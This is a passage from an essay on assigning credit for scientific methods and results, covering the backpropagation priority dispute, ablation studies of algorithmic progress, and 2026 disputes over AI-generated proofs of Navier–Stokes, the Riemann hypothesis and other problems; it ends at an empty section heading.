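Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun received the 2018 Turing Award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that have made deep neural networks a critical component of computing. John Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks".

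Schmidhuber argues that these awards honour people who republished older methods, and that official accounts leave out the originators. He disputes the Turing Award announcement's statement that the use of neural networks to recognise patterns began in the 1980s, and he is right about this. Rosenblatt's machine was learning to classify 400-pixel images around 1960. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Soviet Ukraine, published a working method for training networks with many layers, and a 1971 paper described a network with eight.

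Schmidhuber's main complaint is that several researchers who republished backpropagation in the 1980s failed to cite the earlier work, even in later surveys. He calls this "plagiarism" and says that it may be unintentional. That is a very broad use of the word, because it would make plagiarists of most people in the multiple discoveries Merton described.

After Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, Schmidhuber published a critique listing six "false and/or misleading" attributions in the press release, including the invention of backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports that Hinton replied on Reddit in April 2020, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," and called press reports that he had "completely wrong". He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his coauthors had failed to cite those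 people because they did not know the history. He claimed credit for clearly demonstrating that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which he said made it popular.

Rumelhart had given a similar answer in a 1995 interview. He counted at least three independent discoveries and conceded that "maybe we should have done better scholarship", but said the earlier inventors had not done anything with the method.

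Hinton and Schmidhuber agree on who invented backpropagation. In 2015 Schmidhuber wrote that an inventor should get credit for inventing a method and a popularizer for popularizing it. He added that anyone who reinvents something must say so once they find out. The remaining question is whether Hinton and others acknowledged the earlier work promptly and prominently enough. Hinton's 2020 statement was clear, but it came 34 years after the *Nature* paper.

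The wording of each award affects how much earlier work counts against it. The Turing citation credits the three winners with making neural networks important, and they have a strong claim to that whoever had the ideas first. The Nobel citation credits "discoveries and inventions", so Amari's 1972 paper is a more serious objection to that award. Schmidhuber pressed this objection after the award. A defender of Hopfield can answer that his analysis of the network was new and led others to build on it.

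Hinton's share of the Nobel Prize rested mainly on the Boltzmann machine, not on backpropagation. In the 1980s Terrence Sejnowski, who had helped invent the Boltzmann machine, found that backpropagation was about ten times as fast. If the committee had rewarded the method that worked best in practice, it would also have had to consider Linnainmaa's and Werbos's claims to credit.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that his history seems to involve a conflict of interest, because it features his own team's work prominently. He answers that he knows the subject better than others and that future historians can correct any bias. His dates and citations are useful because anyone can check them, but his judgements of what counts as the same method need more care. He calls Kelley's method a precursor because it lacked the generality and efficiency of the later one. Yet he says that his own group published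 a kind of *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, in 1991. That system also looks more like a precursor by the standard he applies to Kelley, because he says it lacked a normalisation step and other operations found in standard transformers.

### Removing a method to measure its worth

None of the four rules measures how much a method contributed. One way to measure this is an *ablation*, in which researchers replace one part of a modern system with an older version, retrain the system, and see how much worse it performs. They can express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, as Davidson and colleagues did for prompting. A part provides a gain of a factor of two if the system needs twice as much training computation to perform as well without it.

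Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used this method to find the sources of progress in training language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that new algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a small transformer one at a time, including the method for updating the weights and the way the network represents word order. Most of the changes affected training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

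Multiplying the separately measured gains also overstated their combined effect. The product was 21.7, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an *LSTM*, the older kind of language network it replaced. Some of the improvements must overlap, perhaps because they solve the same problem in different ways.

Credit is hard to divide into shares when the methods' effects overlap. Suppose two methods each double efficiency alone but only triple it together. Whichever one researchers add first gets credit for a factor of 2, and the other gets 1.5. If they instead remove either one from the finished system, it gets credit for only 1.5. Any exact percentage assigned to an inventor therefore depends on the order in which researchers tested the methods.

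### Why a precursor can look minor

The advantage of the transformer over the LSTM grew as Gundlach and colleagues increased the computation.

| Level of computation | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Very small experiments | 7.9 times |
| Larger experiments | 29 times |
| Typical budgets of 2017 | About 77 times |
| Typical budgets of 2023 | 352 times, by extrapolation |

*The last row is for an early style of transformer. The others include later improvements.*

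The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates. Once researchers subtract the part of the loss that no model could remove, the rest falls roughly as a power of the computation C. If it is aC^(−α) for the old design and bC^(−β) for the new one, the new design can match the old one's loss with less computation by a factor of

gain = k × C^(1 − α/β)

Here k is a constant that depends on a, b and β. The gain is the same at every scale if α equals β, and grows with C if β is larger. For example, if α is three quarters of β, every 10,000-fold increase in computation makes the gain ten times as large.

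A method with a better exponent can even start out worse. Suppose the new method needs ten times as much computation as the old one at today's budget, so its gain is 0.1. With the same exponents, it would match the old method once budgets had grown 10,000-fold and be ten times as efficient after another 10,000-fold. Anyone who tested it today would reject it, and its inventor would look like a minor figure until budgets grew large enough for it to outperform the old method. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that limits on computation could stop researchers from finding such methods at all.

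The cost of computation may be part of the reason that early work on neural networks had so little effect. Schmidhuber estimates that computation became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. Linnainmaa could not have trained a network like NETtalk on the computers of 1970 at any reasonable cost. But nobody ran scaling experiments then, and cost was not the only obstacle. Hinton at first objected to backpropagation itself, for example because training might get stuck at a poor solution, and many researchers believed that real neurons could send only all-or-nothing signals.

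Estimates of how much the transformer contributed vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 103 transformers with 127 other models and estimated a gain of about 7 times. On a log scale, that is about 20% of all algorithmic progress in nine years. Gundlach and colleagues cite a gain of 60 times from the same research, which would be about 40%. Their own extrapolation attributes 72% of the gains they could account for to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more at larger scales.

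The 72% is the least secure of these figures. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in an exponent into a large error in the gain. The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform, because researchers have spent years finding the best settings for large transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how to scale up LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. The evidence that the gap widens with scale is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of its size in 2023.

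Measuring efficiency also misses some contributions. Some changes make training more stable, so that a long run doesn't fail halfway, but don't reduce computation by much. Others let the same computation finish sooner on the same chips. A study that counts only operations would give the inventors of either kind almost no credit.

A method can also be essential even if none of its inventors was. Nobody could train today's networks without backpropagation or something like it, but the field would probably have had it only slightly later without Rumelhart, since David Parker also described it in 1985 and LeCun proposed a form of it in his 1987 thesis. By Merton's reasoning, the more often people invent a method independently, the less its existence depends on any one of them.

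## Crediting results that AI systems produce

The people with rival claims to backpropagation all worked out the method themselves. But when an AI system writes a proof, credit could go to the company that built the model, the person who prompted it, the people whose ideas it drew on, or the people who make the output readable. A September 2026 dispute over one of the most famous problems in mathematics involved all four.

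### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which they call a *blow-up*. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Many researchers also study the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, because they see a blow-up there as a step towards one in Navier–Stokes.

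In the *unforced* version of either problem, no outside force acts on the fluid once it is moving, while in the *forced* version one does. The force has to be smooth, since one that isn't could produce unlimited speed by itself. A blow-up in either version settles the Navier–Stokes prize problem.

Most recent attempts relied on computer simulation. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers, and by 2023 they had a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations. But their force was not smooth. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, sketches the method with two equations:

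N(u_lo) = f_lo

N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi

Here u is the flow, f is the force, and N stands for the laws of motion. The mathematician starts from a flow u_lo, which needs the force f_lo, and adds a correction u_hi made of much finer ripples. A good correction makes the flow noticeably wilder but needs only a tiny extra force, f_hi. Repeating this forever, with finer ripples each time, gives a flow that blows up.

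Infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. For example, the waves sin(4ⁿx)/2ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to a jagged curve with no slope anywhere. If their heights shrink much faster, as 1/2^(n²), the sum is smooth. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's successors therefore had to make the extra forces shrink fast enough to keep the total smooth.

### From 15 August to 8 September

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the forced approach for about a year. They describe it as a private project that involved neither employer, and they used several models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On 15 August 2026, they obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, a related model. They had checked the proof in Lean by 22 August.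 Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read", and they began rewriting it for human readers.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's side of what followed. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others looked for a blow-up.

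Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, the unforced Euler equations, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex to collect and pass on each group's most useful findings. The agents had a proof by 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. The group that found it had around 10,000 agents running at once, and OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026).

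On 3 September, Buckmaster had written to a mathematician at OpenAI because rumours about the pair's work were spreading and Alpöge had heard that details had reached the company. The mathematician offered computing power and asked for more information to avoid competing. On 6 September, after a Lean check that took another 17 hours, OpenAI staff spoke to Buckmaster twice. OpenAI says it had believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and only then learned that their result was for the forced Euler equations.

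Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers just before midnight on 7 September, earlier than they had planned. OpenAI announced its result about 12 hours later, on 8 September.

| Who | Equations | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | A version of Euler | Not smooth | By 2023 |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge | Euler, Boussinesq | Smooth | 15 August 2026, public on 7 September |
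| OpenAI | Euler | None | Early September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth | 5 September 2026, public on 8 September |
| Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Euler | None | Public by 20 November 2026 |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None | Public by 20 November 2026 |

The last two rows come from Tao (2026), *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A force of zero is smooth, so the pair's November theorem on Navier–Stokes is stronger than OpenAI's and would have settled the prize problem by itself. The pair also released a result on fluid in porous rock, but Tao notes that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already handled that equation.

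Priority for the individual theorems is therefore fairly clear. OpenAI accepts that the pair were first with forced Euler, and the pair did not claim to have solved the prize problem in September. They had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. The dispute is about how OpenAI came to solve the problem that week and whom it owed for that.

### User data, authorship and similar proofs

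Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its new model had been trained on the drafts or had access to them. He says staff told him the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. He also wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

OpenAI replied on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. TNW reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also denied that people or AI systems had searched user data. But OpenAI said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this "unlikely". The next evening, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that nothing Buckmaster had entered into Codex in the previous two months could have affected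 the system, even through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

The denial goes back two months from that statement, to early July, so it covers the breakthrough of 15 August and the drafts that followed, but not the earlier part of the year-long project. It mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) noted on 12 September that OpenAI had published neither the evidence behind the denial nor its agents' full logs. Outsiders therefore had to rely mostly on the company's word.

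The accounts of authorship differ more sharply. Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers. Under the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would also write the paper presenting OpenAI's proof. He says Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

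Bubeck replies in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* that he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. He adds that the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models on Euler, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. The two men may partly be describing the same request, since Buckmaster's second offer also concerned a paper on OpenAI's proof. They still disagree about how Bubeck worded it, and nobody has published a recording.

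Bubeck's first text message to Alpöge offered the pair "all the academic accolades" for Navier–Stokes. The offer was strange because they had not proved the theorem, but it fits OpenAI's statement that it thought they had. The message also said the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster disputes this, and OpenAI's own account describes a good deal of direction by staff, who chose the problems, moved the agents and passed findings between groups. Very little of that direction seems to have been mathematical, since Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

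OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the proofs' approaches "appear to be different". Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck said the model solved Euler by totally different means from the pair's, but the proof for Navier–Stokes followed a similar method to theirs.

Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else trying the forced route, and didn't think a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. But the official problem includes forced versions, and OpenAI says it assigned them to separate groups of agents. Those agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one from Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan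 Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Published work could therefore explain the similarity, though a tip may also have influenced how OpenAI divided its agents. Dated prompts could show whether it did.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration about AI companies and mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories argue that solving problems is only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight", and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They say companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They also think AI-conceived ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians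 develop them and pass them on.

More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Tao's signature carried particular weight because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

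Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with the letter that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects its ranking of aims. He writes that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and that neither temperament is wrong. Gowers, a Fields medallist, discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to models but has never paid him. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one person to absorb fully.

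In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) accepts the criticism of the companies but thinks the mathematical community also doesn't nurture students and ideas in the way the signatories claim. He finds it ironic that the signatories complain of haste when they had no time to consult more widely themselves.

The complaint about rushed announcements is the best supported. Buckmaster apologised for one of his own papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop", and blamed its early release on outside pressure. The disagreement over aims also affects credit. If the aim is understanding, whoever explains a proof has done much of the important work, but if it is to settle the question, most of the credit belongs to whoever settled it.

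### An experiment with unpublished notes

In October 2026, an internal Claude model refuted two conjectures about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The first concerns 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Known methods took time roughly proportional to n² for n numbers, and the conjecture was that no method could achieve a smaller power, such as n^1.99. The second concerns all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The conjectured limit for n points was n³.

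Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, received the proof and wrote it up with a colleague. She recognised the approach as her own. In 2019 other researchers had published related conjectures that she was sure were false, and she had devised a way to refute them. Her method required a suitable *tensor*, here a three-dimensional table of numbers that describes a way to multiply matrices. Her first choice failed, and so did a few others that her student Shyan Akmal tried. Akmal wrote up the attempts in notes that nobody had touched since March 2023.

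To find out how close they had been, she gave the notes to two public models weaker than the internal one. She also attached the 2019 paper and a 1982 paper by Don Coppersmith that contains two more tensors. She told the models to use the approach in the notes with one of those tensors, and not to use the internet. She then repeated the test without the notes.

| Material supplied | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
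|---|---|---|
| Both papers and the 2023 notes | Solved in 19 min 44 s (one run) | Solved in 27 min 1 s (one run) |
| Both papers only | Failed in three runs | Failed in three runs |

This was the key step. Fable 5.1 spent another 31 minutes on a second prompt, and Opus 5.5 spent about 45. From there, known results led to faster algorithms for both problems. Vassilevska Williams concluded that she and Akmal had been about one hour of Claude's time away from the discovery.

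The experiment is good evidence that the notes contained a valuable idea. If the notes had made no difference and the eight runs were otherwise alike, the chance that the only two successes would be the two runs with notes would be 1 in 28, or about 4%. But eight runs are too few to estimate success rates precisely. The six failures without the notes are compatible with a success rate of almost 40%, and one success per model is little evidence of how often each would succeed with them.

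A more serious limit is that Vassilevska Williams already knew the answer when she wrote the prompts. She could attach the right paper and tell the models to try its tensors, which nobody had thought to do in 2023. She argues that people in the field knew the paper and would eventually have thought to use it. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A better test would be to attach the notes and a dozen papers on tensors, only one of them useful, and run each version 20 times.

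The experiment also can't show how the internal model found the proof, because Vassilevska Williams had no access to its reasoning. The notes were unpublished, so the model probably never saw them and may have reached the same approach from published work. If so, she and Akmal have a strong claim to having had the idea first, but their notes did not cause the result. She also believes Claude could succeed only because of the field's accumulated work. Testing that would require training a similar model without the relevant papers.

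### What counts as independent?

Results count as a multiple discovery only if different groups reached them independently. Independence is harder to judge when a company can start work after hearing a rumour and finish within a week, using a model trained on much of the same material as its rivals' models.

| What may have passed between the teams | How it could help | Evidence in the Navier–Stokes case |
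|---|---|---|
| News of a success | Shows that the problem is worth trying now | OpenAI says rumours prompted its effort |
| The general approach | Narrows the search | Buckmaster suspects it, and OpenAI denies it |
| Unpublished drafts | Could supply parts of the proof | OpenAI denies it, without an outside check |
| Published papers | Supply the basic method | Both teams built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa |

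A rumour can be valuable even if it contains no mathematics. If an attempt costs $5 million and a company gives it a 5% chance of success, the expected cost per solution is $100 million, which few companies would pay for a theorem. If a rumour raises the estimated chance to 50%, the expected cost falls to $10 million. By OpenAI's own account, its decision to look for a proof was not independent, even if its agents worked out the proof independently.

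Similar work can appear at the same time by coincidence. On the same day as the pair's papers, another group released work on the unforced Euler equations, which Tao called "completely independent". That group had used a neural network to find a promising candidate for a blow-up, but had not proved that the candidate works. With several groups so close to an answer, someone would probably have settled the question soon.

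Near-simultaneous announcements by two laboratories need the same care. One pair, on 26 October 2026, concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result the year's most important in computational complexity, at least for now.

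Anthropic released its proof first, but a lead of less than a day is poor evidence of which system found a proof first. The shared date is mostly evidence of how the companies timed publication. If each had picked a day at random within the same three months, they would have had about a 1 in 90 chance of picking the same one, so one probably timed its release in response to the other, or both responded to the same rumour. The proofs could still be independent, but outsiders would need dated logs from both companies and a comparison of the arguments to establish that.

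Even laboratories that have no contact with each other train their models on many of the same papers. If two of these models find the same proof, they are like two students who solve a problem after reading the same textbook. Neither copied the other, but the shared papers deserve some of the credit, and the match is weaker evidence of two separate insights.

### Four candidates for credit

The model's builders have a strong claim to credit for the Navier–Stokes result. If Bubeck is right that his team could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics, most of the new reasoning came from the system they had built. But a rule that always credits builders would give OpenAI a share of the credit for the forced Euler theorem, because Buckmaster and Alpöge used Codex as well as Claude, even though OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on that theorem. The builders also contribute less when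 the hard idea comes from elsewhere. Given the 2023 notes, two public models could do what had otherwise required an unreleased model.

The prompter's credit depends on how much of the solution the prompts contain, as with step-by-step prompting. Buckmaster and Alpöge chose an unusual approach, pursued it for a year and reworked the output. OpenAI's staff mainly managed a search, which took skill and a lot of money but apparently few ideas about fluids. Someone who only pastes in the statement of a famous problem contributes very little, because anyone with the same model could do it. Access to the model then matters most, which explains why the European Mathematical Society worried that OpenAI's model was not generally available.

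Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have the best-supported claim to credit of anyone who contributed earlier ideas. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, which is unusually good evidence because Buckmaster would gain more credit himself by playing their work down. However, they did not prove the theorem, and Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves".

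The people who explain a proof usually come last when credit is assigned, but AI has made their work more important. Vassilevska Williams and her colleague removed parts of Claude's argument that existing results already covered, added missing citations, replaced a randomized method with a deterministic one, and strengthened the theorem. They stated on the first page that they had not found the proof, which seems the right way to claim credit for the work they did.

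Some proofs appear without an explanation. In November 2026, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an extension of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof exists only as an enormous Lean file, which Tao expects will take some time to digest. Whoever extracts the main ideas may well be the first person to understand why the theorem is true, even though they will not have been the first to prove it.

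These contributions should be credited separately. A fair credit line for the prize problem would state that an OpenAI model, directed by OpenAI staff, had found the first known proof by 5 September 2026, using a method closely related to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. It would also state that rumours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work prompted the attempt.

### Proposed rules and objections to them

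In June 2026, three months before the dispute, mathematicians proposed rules in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The declaration asks researchers to disclose the AI tools and computing resources they use, and says that only people should receive credit and bear responsibility. It also asks authors to actively look for the sources of an AI system's ideas, and to say in the paper if they can't attribute an idea properly. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

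The rule that only people can be authors makes sense because someone has to answer for mistakes and missing citations, and a model cannot. The Navier–Stokes paper lists OpenAI as its author, so readers have no particular person to hold responsible. But if it had listed OpenAI's staff instead, people who by Bubeck's account had no research-level knowledge of the subject would have received credit for a major theorem in it. The rule would work better if papers listed who takes responsibility for a result separately from who contributed ideas.

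Authors can disclose which model they used, but they may not know where its ideas came from. Vassilevska Williams points out that a model may supply hints from other people's research without attribution, so even honest authors can misjudge their own contribution. This is the "subconscious plagiarism" that worried Aletheia's developers. Admitting that the sources are uncertain is better than claiming the ideas, but authors could easily start adding a standard admission without searching for the sources. Requiring them to describe their search briefly, with the queries and the date, would make that harder.

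Alper and colleagues also want results to appear in peer-reviewed venues, not only in press releases. Unlike Lean, reviewers can catch missing citations. But review is slow, and it alone would not have protected Buckmaster and Alpöge, who lost their chance to finish a careful paper because they waited. Wright (2026) reports in *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* that Tao drew a worrying conclusion from the episode: if a mere rumour can set off a huge AI effort, researchers have a reason to stop sharing promising directions.

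The pair could have protected their priority for forced Euler without hurrying the paper by publishing a cryptographic hash of their Lean file on 22 August. But the hash would not have stopped OpenAI from using the rumour to reach the next theorem.

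## A worked example: when AI first solved an open mathematical problem

Well-informed people give dates from 1996 to 2026 for when AI first solved an open mathematical problem. Several of these dates are right, because "AI", "solved" and "open" can each mean more than one thing.

For this example, a problem is open if someone has posed it publicly and a search finds no earlier answer. A system solves the problem if it settles the question as posed, with a proof or a counterexample. Beating an old record isn't enough unless the new value is the best possible. The date is the day the complete argument first existed, if the evidence shows it. Otherwise, it is the day the public heard of the solution, with "by" written before the date. Standards will differ on how much human help they allow and whether they count programs that learned nothing from data as AI.

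A trend line is no use here, because developers rarely gave successive models the same open problems. Counting only solved problems also leaves out partial progress. For language models, the count of complete solutions stays near zero until the end of 2025 and then rises sharply, but it omits the records that such models broke in 2023 and 2025.

### A theorem prover and two record-breakers

In the 1930s the American mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them allow statements joined by "or" to be reordered and regrouped. The third is

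n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where + means "or" and n means "not". Ordinary logic obeys this equation, as anyone can check by trying "true" and "false" for x and y. Robbins wanted to know the reverse, whether everything that obeys the three equations is a Boolean algebra. The logician Alfred Tarski and his students tried to find out and failed.

In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the answer is yes. The successful run took about eight days. EQP combined equations mechanically and simplified the results, following search rules that McCune had chosen. It also had an easier target than Tarski did, because Steve Winker had shown that deriving a simpler condition would be enough. The proof was short enough for mathematicians to check by hand.

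EQP had precursors. In the 1960s an interactive program called SAM helped its users settle a small open question in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, though the users steered its search. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They devised the argument themselves and used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, paired a language model with an automatic scorer. The model rewrote part of a short program, the scorer measured how well the new version did, and the best versions went into later prompts. Its best-known result concerns *cap sets*, which are easiest to picture with the card game Set. Each of the 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if each feature is the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection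 of cards that contains no set, and the largest possible one has 20 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and FunSearch found a cap set of 512, where the previous record was 496.

People supplied the scorer and most of the program, and the model improved one function. Any two cards determine the third that would complete a set, so a computer can easily check the result by testing 130,816 pairs. FunSearch improved a record but did not prove that 512 is the maximum.

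AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system of the same type, did this on a larger scale. Quanta Magazine reports that a team had tried it on 67 problems by late May 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician on the team, thought an expert could have made any one of the improvements with a few months' work. People still had to set up each problem, and they found that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help.

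### Problem 728 and the unit distance problem

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved the whole of Erdős problem 728, as the forum had reworded it, and a search found no earlier answer. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway when told that a problem was unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine, they learned to describe problems to it as easier than they were. Such a prompt contains no mathematics, so it detracts little from the model's achievement. The feedback on what the question meant helped more. Terence Tao described the solution as "more or less autonomous", as The Decoder reported, and the qualification seems right.

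The unit distance problem is far more important. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. But a circle of radius √65 around a grid point passes through 16 others, because 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 therefore gives each point away from the edge 16 neighbours at distance 1. With well-chosen larger circles, Erdős got about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. If he was right, the exponent approaches 1 as n grows, even for the best arrangements.

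On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. The proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that it can be 0.014. If C were 1, the new exponent would exceed the old one only once n had more than 10³⁰ digits. A computer can check a cap set directly, but it cannot count the pairs among that many points, so the only way to check this result is to check the proof.

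Erdős's grid corresponds to the *Gaussian integers*, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős used more and more primes within this one number system to find circles through many points, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of larger number systems. Each system gives a regular lattice in many dimensions, and projecting part of it onto the plane gives the points.

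OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose one that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex. These nine mathematicians also published a shorter proof based on the model's.

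They also found important precursors. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had produced the special numbers the proof needs in a similar way. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that suitable series of number systems exist, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had proved more than the model's proof needed. None of them had applied these ideas to unit distances. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, objected that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work.

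The proof is older than its announcement. The nine mathematicians cite Bloom's web page on the problem with an access date of 9 May, which suggests that they were already working on the proof by then.

### Two Millennium problems

Scientific American counted Navier–Stokes as only the second of the seven Millennium problems to be solved. The dispute over credit doesn't change the date by which OpenAI's agents had their proof, which Lean then confirmed.

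The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean without a paper. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

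The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted it. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

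These checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but they don't show where the ideas came from. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and cites a number theorist's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof's precursors will be hard to list until someone explains the argument. One known earlier step is a weaker result about the same function, which Anthropic had published in August. Claude found that result after staff asked it to tackle the hypothesis itself.

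### The candidates side by side

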